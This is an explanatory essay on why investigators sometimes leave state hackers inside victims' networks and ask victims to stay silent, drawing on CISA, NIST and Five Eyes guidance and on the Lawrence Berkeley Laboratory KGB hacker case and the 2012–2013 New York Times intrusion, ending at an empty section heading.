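# Leaving State Hackers Undisturbed and Victims Quiet: The Counterintelligence Case, and Its Cost if a Frontier AI Model Is Stolen

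## Why investigators leave intruders in place and ask victims to stay silent

Governments spy on one another, and on companies, by breaking into computer networks. A victim that finds a state intruder (a hacker or team working for a government's intelligence or military service) would normally lock the intruder out, repair the machines and tell whoever has lost data. Investigators sometimes ask the victim instead to leave the intruder alone for weeks or months, watch, and tell almost nobody. Such requests are part of counterintelligence, the work of discovering, understanding and frustrating another state's spying. The best documented cases date from 1986 to 2026 and involve research laboratories, newspapers, government personnel files and, more recently, the developers of AI models.

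On the day a victim discovers a break-in, it usually knows very little but still has several decisions to make. In 2004 the network-monitoring specialist Richard Bejtlich described a typical start in TaoSecurity's *Benefits of Short Term Incident Containment*. An analyst notices a rise in the small control messages that machines use to test a connection, and finds that somebody is using them as a hidden back door. The analyst cannot yet tell how the intruder got in or how many other machines the intruder controls. This was the common case in Bejtlich's consulting work, where defenders seldom saw a break-in from its beginning.

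### Eviction, warning and publicity

Eviction means removing the intruder, ideally by closing every route into the network at the same time. Warning means telling the people whose data is at risk and other organisations the intruder may have reached. Publicity means telling everyone. Each can happen without the others, though victims and investigators often treat them as a single choice between action and silence. For example, a company can evict an intruder on the first night and tell no one, and an agency can keep watching an intruder while passing technical details to other agencies in confidence.

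*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly separates four kinds of communication: coordination among the responders; formal notification of affected customers, employees and regulators; communication with the public; and the sharing of threat information with other organisations.

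Victims can also stay silent in public while reporting promptly to the government. Under the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US civilian agencies must notify CISA within an hour of determining that they have an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate explains in its *Guidelines for cyber security incidents* (2026) that it uses such reports to identify trends and develop new defensive advice, which is one way of warning others without naming the victim.

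The decisions affect one another. A letter to every employee effectively makes the breach public, and an intruder who loses all access overnight will know they have been discovered even without a public announcement. It is still useful to consider the decisions separately, because a good reason for postponing a press release may not be a reason to leave a spy connected to the payroll system.

### How an intruder finds out

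State intruders rarely depend on one way in. In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries described the methods of a cluster of Chinese state hackers that overlaps with the group known as Salt Typhoon, in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). On routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, these hackers added their own addresses to the list of those allowed access, opened extra ports, installed their own login keys, created accounts and built tunnels that blended into normal traffic. A defender who finds and closes one of these routes leaves any others open.

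CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by the cyber security authorities of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), also lists early password resets among the common mistakes of incident handling. The intruder probably holds several passwords, or has access to the whole directory of accounts, and will switch to another password, create a new account or forge the digital tickets that prove a login.

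Intruders also read their victims' email. NSA and its partners report that the Chinese hackers often broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to look for signs that somebody had noticed them. If the security team emails the chief executive about the intrusion, the intruder may read the message before the chief executive does.

A tip-off is any act, public or technical, from which an intruder can infer that the victim has discovered them. Even a small act can be enough. CISA tells federal agencies to phone the users of compromised machines rather than email them, and to keep malware samples off public analysis services, which the intruder can also check. The Five Eyes agencies caution even against pinging the intruder's server or looking up its name. Blocking that server can tip off the intruder and also make the defender lose sight of the traffic, because network addresses are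 cheap and the intruder moves to a new one.

How an intruder will react to a tip-off is less certain. The five agencies fear that the intruder will hide their tracks or take more damaging action, such as setting off ransomware (software that encrypts the victim's files for extortion). Bejtlich disagreed about the second danger, writing in the TaoSecurity post that the risk of a last-minute wipe was never a factor in the decision to cut an intruder off. He seems right about spies most of the time, because wiping a server would end the access their employer wanted. A spy is more likely to go quiet and make their access harder to remove, which may well be worse for the defender.

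### What waiting can gain

The most practical reason to wait is to find every foothold before evicting the intruder. CISA notes in its federal playbook that intruders often keep several back doors and can use them to re-enter areas the defender has already cleaned. Investigators therefore watch where the intruder goes, list the machines, accounts and tunnels in use, and close all of them together. NSA and its partners think that full understanding followed by simultaneous removal "may be necessary" for a lasting eviction. But Nelson and colleagues call the size of an incident one of the hardest things to determine, and no team can prove that it has found the last back door. Under CISA's procedure, defenders therefore keep looking after the eviction and return to the analysis if the intruder reappears. The argument supports waiting until investigators have a good understanding of the intruder's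 access, but not until they are certain they have found everything.

Watching an intruder also produces indicators, the technical traces that let other victims find the same intruder. For *Why the US Doesn't Immediately Halt Hackers During an Attack*, published in late 2014, the journalist Aliya Sternstein asked former officials why several US agencies had let hackers stay for a while. Jasper Graham, a veteran of the National Security Agency (NSA), explained that a sophisticated intrusion has several stages and that perhaps only the fifth, when the intruder copies files, is detectable elsewhere. If defenders cut the connection at the second stage, they don't learn how to recognize the fifth.

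The value of watching an intruder depends on the kind of indicator investigators collect. CISA distinguishes simple indicators, such as an internet address, from rules that recognise malicious files and from patterns of behaviour. Simple indicators soon go out of date because intruders change their infrastructure between campaigns, and advanced intruders may use different infrastructure against each target. Patterns of behaviour stay useful for longer but take longer to observe. The chance to learn more therefore justifies a long watch only if investigators share the short-lived indicators as they find them. An address they withhold for three months may protect nobody by the time they release it. But any recipient who immediately blocks a newly shared address may reveal the investigation to the intruder.

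Of the investigators' aims, tracing the operator depends most on a live connection. Intruders usually relay their traffic through hop points, which are hacked computers between them and the victim. The Chinese hackers in the thirteen-country advisory also used rented virtual servers. Investigators work backwards from the victim. They find the nearest relay, get access to its records or traffic, identify the machine behind it and repeat the process. If the intruder stops connecting, the trail ends at whichever relay they have reached. Patrick Howard, a former security chief at the US nuclear regulator, told Sternstein that finding out an intruder's origin, intent and target was a real reason not to lock the intruder out immediately. The benefit to the victim is doubtful. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced, described the hunt for the attacking machine as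 potentially time-consuming and futile, and a distraction from limiting the damage.

Another reason to wait is to collect evidence for criminal charges. Graham told Sternstein that if an agency announces a breach on day one, the intruder will stop work and destroy or remove their tools. Even if the intruder does nothing, the contents of a computer's memory vanish when somebody switches it off or rebuilds it, which is why the Five Eyes agencies consider it a mistake to repair systems before collecting evidence. Prosecutors will also want records of who handled each item and when. But a competent team can copy memory, disks and logs in hours or days, so preserving existing evidence justifies only a short delay. The case for a longer delay rests on evidence of what the intruder has yet to do, and the victim suffers further losses while investigators gather it.

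A takedown is a coordinated operation that disables an intruder's tools or infrastructure, often across many victims. It works best when the intruder has not yet switched to new ones. NSA and its partners warn that cleaning up one network may lead the intruders to conceal themselves on others, and may disrupt wider investigations and operations already in progress. An early eviction can therefore harm other victims, which is probably the best reason for a government to coordinate victims at all. But a company sees only its own network, so it has to trust that an operation exists, that it will happen soon, and that it is worth the loss of what the intruder will copy in the meantime.

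Some investigators want to use the connection to feed the intruder false material. The usual tool is a honeypot, a decoy system or file that lets defenders watch an intruder at little risk. Tim Ryan, a former FBI agent who oversaw cybercrime cases, suggested to Sternstein that a government might plant bogus papers during trade talks, or take up the spy's limited time with worthless files. Ryan was speaking hypothetically, and Sternstein reports no case in which this worked. The article also uses the word honeypot for a real, compromised system that the owner leaves open, which is an important difference because real data is then exposed.

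The last reason is to keep the adversary from learning which of its operations have been detected. A service that runs hundreds of intrusions does not know which ones its opponents have found. An announcement reveals that a tool has been discovered, so the service can retire it and keep the rest. It may also reveal the date of discovery, which gives the service reason to doubt whatever it collected after that. If nothing is announced, the service goes on trusting access that its opponents have already found. The logic is sound, but the benefit is nearly impossible to measure from outside. The logic also provides no point at which to end the silence, so taken alone it would justify permanent secrecy about every breach.

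Set against the three decisions, the reasons come apart:

| Reason for waiting | Leave the intruder connected? | Hold back private warnings? | Hold back public notice? | Lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding every foothold | Yes | Only those likely to leak | Yes | The eviction takes place |
| Indicators for others | Yes | No, warnings are the purpose | For a while | Watching teaches little that is new |
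| Tracing the operator | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | The trail reaches someone or goes cold |
| Evidence for charges | Briefly | No, if recipients are discreet | Briefly | Investigators have their copies |
| Preparing a takedown | Often | Often | Yes | The operation takes place |
| Feeding false material | Yes, in a decoy | No | Yes | The intruder grows suspicious |
| Hiding which operations succeeded | No | Sometimes | Yes | No natural end |

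Only the first of these reasons mainly serves the victim. The others serve future victims, prosecutors or the state, while the victim and the people whose records it holds bear the risk.

### Official advice since 2020

The Five Eyes advisory of September 2020 recommends that responders first collect the relevant artifacts, logs and data for analysis, then act against the intruder without tipping them off, and finally consider outside help to make sure the intruder is gone. CISA's website now labels its notice of the advisory as archived content that may not reflect current policy, while the version on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website (2020) has no such label.

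Newer guidance gives essentially the same advice. CISA asks federal agencies to identify the intruder's activity as completely as they can before containment, and to weigh that against the risk of letting the intruder persist in the meantime. The thirteen-country advisory of 2025 tells defenders to decide the sequence of containment before they disable anything, to capture live evidence, and only then to remove the intruder. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (July 2025) announced software that helps defenders build an eviction plan from a database of countermeasures. Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, said in remarks published by MeriTalk that organisations had struggled for years to find the right steps and the right order for them.

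NSA and its partners recommend careful sequencing, but they add in the same passage that defenders must still comply with the data breach notification rules where they operate. The advice to avoid tipping off intruders therefore doesn't give anyone a general licence to keep quiet.

NIST has also changed its position on watching attackers. In 2012 it accepted that an organisation might redirect an attacker to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to gather evidence. It wrote that other ways of monitoring an attacker "should not be used", and that an organisation which knowingly let a compromise continue might be liable if the attacker used its systems to attack others. In the corresponding passage of 2025, Nelson and colleagues keep the sandbox, the consultation with lawyers and the warning that delay can be dangerous, but drop the prohibition and the sentence about liability. Elsewhere they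 advise responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. NIST now treats watching an attacker as a matter of judgment, though it hardly endorses the practice. Australia's government is similarly cautious. A control in its security manual, in the copy that Polemos AI hosts, requires legal advice before anyone allows an intrusion to continue to collect more data or evidence.

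Nearly all of this official advice presents delay as a way to remove the intruder completely. The 2020 advisory mentions "intelligence purposes" only in passing, in a note on how to contain an attacker without alerting them. If investigators ask a victim to wait for a takedown or a prosecution, the published guidance may not recommend waiting for that reason.

### When to contain at once

The standard advice for most incidents is still to contain them quickly, and nothing above changes that. The advice is clearest for ransomware. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* tells victims to identify the affected systems and isolate them immediately, and to take the whole network offline if several parts of it appear to be affected. Even then, responders should coordinate by phone and isolate systems together, because an intruder who notices may spread the ransomware before the network goes down.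 Both kinds of advice reflect a fear of tipping off the intruder. They differ mostly in how long responders wait before acting, which is minutes or hours for ransomware and weeks or months when investigators leave an intruder in place.

In the TaoSecurity post, Bejtlich argues that whether to cut off an intruder or keep watching depends on what the victim already knows. If the defenders saw how the intruder got in and what the intruder did next, they should cut the connection, because more watching would reveal only the intruder's ultimate goal and would risk letting the intruder steal, for example, a database of credit cards. If they know neither the entry point nor the number of compromised machines, they would probably do better to watch first and contain the intrusion once they have a sense of its scope.

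Immediate containment is right when the intruder could do large, irreversible damage next, when the intruder can use the victim's systems to attack others, or when the victim lacks the people and tools to see what the intruder is doing. Leaving an intruder in place without that visibility is neglect. CISA reserves the sandbox for security teams with mature capabilities, and Howard told Sternstein that amateurs are not allowed to do this sort of thing. Watching first is right when the extent of the intrusion is unknown, the losses in the meantime are small or the defenders can limit them, and someone has decided in advance what event will end the wait.

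Defenders can often limit those losses while leaving the intruder in place. The Five Eyes agencies suggest quietly reducing the privileges of compromised accounts when the attacker must not notice. CISA suggests adjusting security tools to slow the intruder's advance, and planting honeytokens, fictitious data whose use raises an alarm. Bejtlich describes "fishbowling", in which the victim reconnects a compromised machine behind controls that restrict the intruder's movements. Each of these measures could tip off the intruder, who may notice, for example, that a password suddenly gives much less access. But an investigator who asks for silence without proposing any of them has made little effort to limit the victim's losses.

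Intelligence officers call weighing what continued watching would teach against the harm it allows a gain-loss judgment. Ryan, speaking to Sternstein, compared it to a wiretap on a drug ring that keeps selling drugs while the police listen. The decision to watch for another day depends on what that day will probably reveal, what the intruder will probably take, and the chance that the intruder will notice and spoil the plan. Files that have already left the network don't affect the decision, because they are gone whether or not the intruder stays. Investigators tend to learn less as the watch goes on, but the losses don't necessarily shrink, so stopping can become the better choice even if nothing new happens, and a mathematical stopping rule can specify exactly when it does.

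Investigators also have to judge separately whether to delay warning victims. An employee whose identity number has leaked could act on a warning today, for instance by watching for fraud, and loses that chance each day the employer stays quiet, even if the intruder left a month ago. Comparing benefit and harm day by day also assumes that the harm builds up gradually, as it does when a spy reads somebody's mail. When the target is a single file and one copy is enough for the thief, as with the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power can run), one more day of watching may put the whole file at risk.

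## Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 1986–1987: following one intruder for ten months

In August 1986 the computer accounts at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were off by 75 cents because somebody had created a user account without a billing address, according to Worldcrunch's *What happened to Karl Koch*. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a federal body that set security standards, reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of its computers. The staff deleted the account, but the intruder stayed in the system. He had system manager privileges, which let him read, change or delete almost anything on the machine.

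Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the laboratory, and his colleagues decided to leave the intruder undisturbed while they recorded his activity and traced him. The main account of the case is Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988). The staff suspected a student prankster and planned a short exercise, but it took nearly a year. Over ten months, they watched the intruder attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. He showed little interest in the laboratory itself, which did no classified research. He used its computers to reach MILNET, a network of thousands of unclassified military computers, and searched the machines he entered for words such as "nuclear", "sdi" and "norad".

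The laboratory's managers chose to keep quiet without any agency having to persuade them, although the laboratory was both a victim and a relay for attacks on other people.

### Watching from outside the computer

The staff first put a printer on every line into the attacked computer. They found that the intruder came in through the ports for X.25, a standard for long-distance data networks, and from then on recorded traffic in both directions on those lines, capturing virtually every session keystroke by keystroke. They recorded with printers and small computers that tapped the cables and ran no software on the attacked machine, so even an intruder with full privileges could not detect them. Stoll rejected using a monitoring program inside the operating system because it would have slowed the machine and warned the intruder, and might have opened new security holes.

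He was looking for such warnings. He checked who was logged in whenever he connected, and left quickly if a system manager was there. He also searched the staff's email for mentions of his activities or the accounts he had stolen. The staff therefore discussed the case by telephone and in meetings. They also sent several false emails for him to read, and these made him feel safer.

The alarms were crude but fast. The staff knew from the printouts which accounts the intruder had stolen, so they set equipment on the incoming lines to look for those names. When one appeared, a modem dialled the operator's pager. Stoll writes that two minutes after a break-in at four in the morning, he was out of bed, logged in to several computers and talking to the FBI.

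Because the staff didn't cut the intruder off on the first night, they saw methods they would otherwise have missed. Within a few days they saw how he became a system manager. A mail feature of the text editor GNU Emacs could move a file into a protected area of the system, and he used it to disguise his own program as one the computer ran routinely. Other habits took longer to observe. He downloaded files of encrypted passwords, encrypted dictionary words on his own computer until some matched, and came back within a week with working passwords. On one machine he created an account and left it untouched for six months before using it.

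### The trace and the bait

The staff traced the connection back one link at a time, first to a port in Oakland belonging to Tymnet, a commercial data network. With a court order and the telephone company's help, they then traced the call to a defence contractor in McLean, Virginia, whose network let any user dial out through its modems. The contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls around the United States, and the investigators learned from its records that the attacks had begun many months before anyone in Berkeley noticed.

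The laboratory alerted the contractor, which tightened access to its modems, but the intruder then reached Berkeley over other links. Tymnet could now identify the calling addresses within seconds, and they pointed to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public dial-up modem in another German city. The intruder had also taken over a computer at the university in Bremen, which traced him from there to the city with the dial-up modem.

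The intruder seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes. Technicians at the Bundespost, the West German postal and telephone service, needed longer than that to narrow the search from a city to a single line, so the laboratory had to give him a reason to stay connected.

The staff wrote fictitious files, full of government jargon, about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile-defence programme. They added a mailing list and form letters saying that a secretary, who did not exist, could send more documents by post. They set alarms on the files and let only the owner and a system manager read them. The intruder found the files while searching the machine and spent more than an hour reading them, and the technicians completed the trace.

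The bait cost almost nothing, exposed no real data and achieved in one session what months of recording had not. The laboratory could perhaps have tried it earlier, because the intruder's search terms had become clear within days. But a long session was useful only once the technicians in Germany were ready to trace it, and arranging that took time. Stoll also suggests offering intruders a choice of subjects, such as financial data, academic gossip and military news, to learn what they want, though he warns against using bait indiscriminately. The case gives anyone planning a long watch today good reason to ask early whether a decoy could shorten it.

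### The letter to a secretary who did not exist

A few months after the intruder read the files, a letter addressed to the invented secretary arrived at the laboratory. The writer, who was in the United States, asked to join the SDI mailing list and requested certain "classified information".

The letter was strong evidence because the secretary's name appeared only in the protected files, and alarms recorded anyone who opened them. Most likely, the man in Germany had copied the details and they had passed, directly or through others, to someone in America. A curious hobbyist would not have needed a contact on another continent. Stoll concluded that this was attempted espionage and left the matter to the FBI.

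The letter came from a man in Pittsburgh, and the FBI found that he had connections to East European governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scientist Foiled ‘Hackers’ Spy Ring* (1989). Nobody seems to have established the whole chain of events. *The KGB Hack 30 Years Later* (2019), a talk at the German hackers' congress 36C3, still listed it as an open question how the man, Laszlo Balogh, knew of the mailing list.

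The keystroke records could probably never have revealed this second person, because they covered only what the intruder did on the laboratory's lines. The letter showed something of what happened to the information afterwards. It came by post, so it could arrive whether or not the intruder was connected. But if the laboratory had locked him out the day after he read the files, he might well have recognised them as a trap.

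### Keeping the harm down

The laboratory limited what the intruder could do. If he began to delete files or damage a system, the operator could disconnect him or disable the command he was using. When he seemed to be entering a sensitive computer or downloading a sensitive file, the staff could inject noise into the line. This could interrupt a theft without alerting him, because it looked like an ordinary network fault.

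The staff also usually contacted the managers of other computers the intruder attacked, though the FBI or military authorities sometimes did so instead. A few managers agreed to leave their systems open, as consenting victims did in later operations against Russian services. More often, managers shut him out at once.

These warnings did not expose the investigation. Stoll writes that, from the intruder's viewpoint, "almost everyone except LBL detected his activity", though almost nobody else had. The intruder was guessing passwords at hundreds of sites and must have expected many of them to refuse him, so he could infer little from one more refusal. In this case, at least, investigators could leave an intruder connected and still warn the people he was attacking.

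Few of those people would have found out by themselves. Only five of the sites he tried to enter contacted the laboratory about it. He tried obvious names and passwords on about 220 machines that were available when he called, and gained some kind of access to about 5 percent of them. That is only about eleven computers, so he presumably got into many of the others he broke into with passwords he had found in people's files and email.

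The safeguards had gaps. The staff could interrupt only what passed through their own lines, and they inferred that the intruder was also entering sites by routes they could not see. They watched him download password files that he later cracked at home. Such files can give access to many more systems than a war plan can, though they may look less sensitive. He also unknowingly caused a physics experiment to lose data.

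The most alarming episode came before the watch began, when the intruder entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time. He believed he was doing no damage, but Stoll thought a patient might have been severely injured if the laboratory had not caught him in time. Operators ready to cut the connection could prevent such an accident only if they knew what the remote computer controlled, and with hundreds of targets they were often unlikely to know.

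Most of what the intruder found was already public, although he also read unclassified summaries of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. Stoll added in the Los Angeles Times that the hackers had learned the dates of future satellite launches, which the Air Force considered sensitive but not secret. Because each file had little value, it was easier to justify letting the intruder continue for another day.

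### Should the laboratory have stayed open?

The laboratory could have closed the security hole, changed every password and gone back to work. That would have avoided embarrassment and stopped the intruder from using the laboratory's computers to attack others. Stoll asked in print whether staying open made the laboratory a party to those attacks, and possibly liable for the damage.

But he had several practical reasons to leave the intruder connected. The laboratory had hundreds of networked computers, so nobody could be sure of changing every password or finding every hidden program. Shutting the intruder out would hardly have reduced his access to MILNET, and the laboratory would have lost the ability to watch him and any chance of tracing him while he was connected. He also thought that tracing, catching and prosecuting intruders was necessary to discourage them.

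The doubt about eviction was well founded. On another occasion the intruder hid programs in a system's software libraries, returned almost a year later and used them to become system manager again, although someone had since repaired the original hole. Even after the trace, the laboratory decided that rebuilding every system and changing all passwords overnight was impractical with more than a thousand users. Instead, it expired passwords, deleted old accounts and kept monitoring the lines. But even an imperfect eviction would have made the intruder's work harder.

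The claim that he would have gone elsewhere is better supported, because something similar happened during the case. When the contractor in Virginia restricted its modems, he lost a route he had used for hundreds of calls, but he soon returned by another. Closing Berkeley would probably have had the same result, except that there might have been no one at the next relay to watch him or telephone his targets.

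Stoll never quite answers his own question about responsibility. The same worry led NIST to warn in 2012 about liability for attacks launched from a system known to be compromised. A laboratory that lets an intruder through because he could use another route still has an obligation to the people he attacks next. The laboratory's warnings did much to meet that obligation, since a manager who got a call could shut the intruder out the same day, and most did. But the owners of machines he entered before anyone could call them had no such choice, and the laboratory accepted the risk on their behalf without asking.

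On balance, the laboratory was right to stay open to the intruder. It held no secrets, it could interrupt him, it warned his targets, and it was almost the only place from which anyone could see him. Without the warnings, the case for staying open would have been much weaker, because the laboratory would have been learning about him by exposing others to harm without their knowledge.

The length of the monitoring is harder to defend. It would naturally have ended once the intruder was traced, but the trace needed help from telephone companies, police forces and a foreign post office. No single American agency had clear responsibility for the case, and police took little interest until someone could put a figure on the losses. Stoll recalls that officials often called it an interesting problem but "not our bailiwick". Some of the ten months were therefore spent finding someone willing to act,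 while the attacks continued. Before an agency asks a victim to wait today, it should settle who is responsible for the case and secure the help needed for a trace.

### The KGB and the German trial

The intruder was Markus Hess, one of a small group of West German hackers who sold material to the KGB, the Soviet security service. According to Worldcrunch, three of the others, Karl Koch, Dirk Brzezinski and Peter Carl, drove to East Berlin in September 1986 and found an officer there who called himself Sergei. That was about a month after the laboratory had noticed the intruder, so the sales began while he was being watched. The people watching him had no way of knowing about them.

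The KGB seems to have overpaid for the files. Worldcrunch puts the total at 90,000 Deutsche Marks over two years. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German ‘Hackers’ Tricked KGB, Paper Says* quotes a German newspaper's figure of up to $164,000 for "largely open information". But the hackers may have sold the KGB something more valuable than files. Stoll told the Los Angeles Times that by the time the German authorities had built their case, the hackers had given the KGB passwords, shown it which systems were open and taught its people how to break in. If so, the delay did more harm than the contents of the files suggest, because the KGB could go on using what it had learned after the hackers had gone.

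A conviction was slow to follow the trace. Guinness World Records' *First incident of cyber-espionage* dates Hess's first arrest to 29 June 1987, but the arrests that led to the trial came only in March 1989. Knight Lightning (1989) reported in the hacker magazine Phrack that Klaus Brunnstein, a German computer scientist, was surprised the authorities had taken so long after Stoll's paper of May 1988. Some of the group were still active in the meantime. Koch told police that in May or June 1988 he and another member, known as Pengo, had broken into a US Defense Department database while two television journalists filmed them. *Avantgarde der Computernutzung* (Erdogan, 2021), a history of German computer culture, quotes this statement and notes that the journalists disputed it.

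The same journalists persuaded Koch to turn himself in, Erdogan writes. Pengo did so too, and the authorities promised both men immunity. According to the timeline from 36C3, the German magazine Quick used Stoll's notes to report on the case in April 1988, Stoll's own paper followed in May, and the two men sought legal help in July. They came forward after the secrecy had ended, so if the long watch helped to produce these witnesses, it seems to have done so largely through the publicity that followed.

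Koch died in May 1989, before the trial, and police concluded that he had killed himself. The other three admitted their guilt in court. In February 1990 the judges convicted them and gave them suspended sentences of two years for Carl, 20 months for Hess and 14 months for Brzezinski. The presiding judge explained that nobody had proved substantial damage to West Germany or its NATO partners, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Guilty of Selling Codes* reported. Helmut Kurth, who had reviewed the discs, printouts and notes for the authorities, recalled in atsec's *The KGB Hackers* (2011) that the affected companies had reported no important losses. He doubted those reports because no company likes to admit that hackers have got in.

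Prosecution was therefore a poor reason to wait ten months. The recordings were good evidence of what Hess had typed, and the trace identified where he was typing. But the espionage case also needed proof of what the group had sold and to whom, which the authorities got from insiders and confessions. The suspended sentences were also a weak deterrent. Exposure may have been a stronger one. Erdogan describes how the affair nearly broke up the Chaos Computer Club, the main association of German hackers, which added the protection of private data to its code of ethics.

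The judge's reasoning also points to a conflict between watching an intruder responsibly and building a criminal case. The laboratory's staff tried to stop Hess whenever he came near something sensitive, and each time they succeeded, prosecutors had less damage to prove.

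## The New York Times, 2012–2013: a company watches state hackers and then publishes

In the autumn of 2012 The New York Times was preparing an article on the fortune built up by relatives of Wen Jiabao, then China's prime minister. Chinese officials warned that publication would have consequences. The day before publication, the paper's security team asked AT&T, which monitored its network, to watch for unusual activity. On 25 October, when the article appeared, AT&T reported that at least three of the paper's computers were communicating with servers it knew from attacks on other companies. The Times reporter Nicole Perlroth told PBS NewsHour that AT&T believed the Chinese military was coordinating those attacks.

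The Times expelled the intruders and then announced the intrusion on 30 January 2013, 97 days after AT&T's alert. The four months cited in many accounts are counted from the break-in, which SC Magazine's *New York Times breach opens anti-virus, attribution debate* dates to 13 September. The paper learned of the intruders six weeks after that. Unlike the laboratory in Berkeley, it had real secrets to protect, above all the names of its reporters' confidential sources.

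### Watching after a failed eviction

The paper first tried to remove the intruders rather than watch them. When it found that they were still inside, it hired Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, on 7 November. The FBI and AT&T were also tracking the group responsible, according to IBTimes UK. But in a memo to staff, the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, credited the watching to the paper's own security experts. TheWrap's *N.Y. Times Attacked by Chinese Hackers* (2013) reproduces the memo in full.

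Mandiant found that the intruders had spent two weeks exploring the network before they reached the domain controller, the machine that holds every employee's username and password. They copied the scrambled passwords, cracked them and used them to enter 53 computers. They installed 45 custom malicious programs, and the paper's antivirus software caught one of them. Richard Bejtlich, then Mandiant's chief security officer, said in Threatpost's *Inside the Targeted Attack on The New York Times* that the intruders could have used hundreds of other machines but concentrated on two people. They were David Barboza, the Shanghai bureau chief, who had written the article, and Jim Yardley, a former Beijing bureau chief.

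Mandiant attributed the attack to a Chinese group it called APT12. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for patient and usually state-backed intruders.) China's defence ministry called the accusation baseless. In Dark Reading, the security specialist Jeffrey Carr also objected that the hackers' working hours, which Mandiant had matched to Beijing, would fit Singapore or Seoul equally well, and that anyone could download one of the tools they used.

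Sulzberger gave two reasons for watching the intruders. The experts wanted to make sure that the intruders were not reaching confidential information, and they wanted to understand the intrusion well enough to expel them and keep them out. The second reason is strong, because AT&T's alert had identified three computers and the investigation found 53. Cleaning only those three would have left most of the intruders' access in place. The first reason is weaker, because watching intruders open a confidential file does not stop them from taking it unless somebody is ready to interrupt them.

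### Reporters' email and employees' passwords

The Times judged the risk tolerable largely because Barboza's article relied on publicly available documents. Perlroth told PBS NewsHour that there was no secret source for the hackers to find. The defenders could also see which documents the intruders took, and considered none of them sensitive. Sulzberger said that nobody had breached the systems holding confidential employee and customer data.

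The executive editor, Jill Abramson, said that experts had found no evidence that anyone had accessed, downloaded or copied sensitive emails or files from the reporting on the Wen family. Her statement covered only that reporting. According to Threatpost, the intruders got into Barboza's email account and read messages and documents. Bejtlich explained in CRN's *Forensic Investigators Track Times Attack Step By Step* that they used custom tools to search a reporter's email for material of interest. A correspondent's mailbox holds messages about many stories. The Wen article was based on public documents, but that did not protect anyone in China who had written to Barboza about a different story.

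For the first two weeks, the paper also did not know what the intruders wanted, so it was accepting a risk that it could not yet describe. The intruders were very active in the week after the article appeared, and especially on the night of the US presidential election, 6 November. Some editors feared that the intruders would shut down the paper's printing or online publishing systems. Mandiant investigated and later judged that they were spies with a narrow interest in two reporters.

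Employees bore part of that risk without knowing it. The intruders probably had everyone's password by the end of September, but The Times asked staff to change their passwords only in the last few weeks before the announcement, and explained why on 30 January. With an earlier warning, an employee who used the same password for a bank or private email account could have changed it there months sooner. The Times had a reason to delay the reset, since intruders still inside its network could steal the new passwords too. But it could have advised staff not to reuse passwords, much as Sulzberger did in his memo, and such routine advice would probably not have alerted anyone.

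### Doubts about who was in control

Two days after the announcement, the security specialist Dave Aitel (2013) posted *The New York Times Plays with Fire* to the mailing list Dailydave, accusing the newspaper and Mandiant of playing games with hackers for the sake of a story. He wrote that they had watched the intruders break into the domain controller, which the intruders could have switched off at any time, crippling the business. He thought that the intruders' orders had probably restrained them, but that even disciplined hackers mistype commands, and that sooner or later a victim would face a hacker who ignored orders.

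Bejtlich (2013) replied on the list that the defenders had not let this happen. Mandiant's chronology supports him, because the intruders reached the domain controller about four weeks before AT&T raised the alarm. He also wrote that the security staff told the reporters only at the very end, which counts against the idea that anyone prolonged the intrusion to get a better article. But if "the reporters" includes Barboza and Yardley, it also means they kept writing to their contacts from compromised accounts.

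Aitel's broader objection was harder to answer. David Laumann (2013), another participant, doubted that the newspaper had been able to "allow" anything, since the intruders were dominant and early attempts to expel them had failed. He suspected that the defenders waited so that they could regain control by shutting the intruders out completely in one step. Changing every password at once would disrupt the business, so it made sense to do it only once. Brian Keefer (2013) thought that watching first was standard practice by then, at least against attackers who were sure to return. Mandiant's slides *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Nick Essner, 2014) give his view some support, reporting that 38 percent of targeted companies in 2012 remained targets after a successful clean-up.

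Laumann was probably right about control. Stoll's staff could watch and interrupt their intruder without his noticing. The defenders at the Times were slowly evicting their intruders and learning what they could along the way. They blocked individual internet addresses while they watched, and the intruders used their large stock of malicious programs to react quickly. After enough blocks, the intruders must have suspected that somebody had found them. Bejtlich told CRN that intruders who sense an eviction switch to stealthier methods, so the blocking may have made the final clean-up harder.

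### An announcement without the technical details

Sulzberger wrote that the paper felt obliged to be open about an attack designed to interfere with its journalism. According to Bejtlich, its reporters and security staff agreed on a publication date to balance the good of the wider community against the paper's need to protect itself. The intruders were evicted before the article ran, so it could not warn them of the eviction.

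Few victims were as open as the Times. Perlroth said the same group had attacked hundreds of other organisations, and that the public had heard about none of those attacks. A former employee told Krebs on Security (2013) that the Washington Post had spent much of 2012 chasing Chinese hackers through its own network and had said nothing publicly. The Post confirmed the story the day it appeared. The Wall Street Journal had described a similar intrusion the day after the Times did. The Times's announcement seems to have made it easier for other victims to speak.

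Those organisations could do little with the article. According to SC Magazine, Roel Schouwenberg, a researcher at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, complained that the industry needed technical details to protect other targets. The Post may have helped them more while staying silent. Its former employee understood that investigators had found a new malicious program there and passed it to Symantec so that Symantec's antivirus software could recognise it.

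### The case for saying nothing

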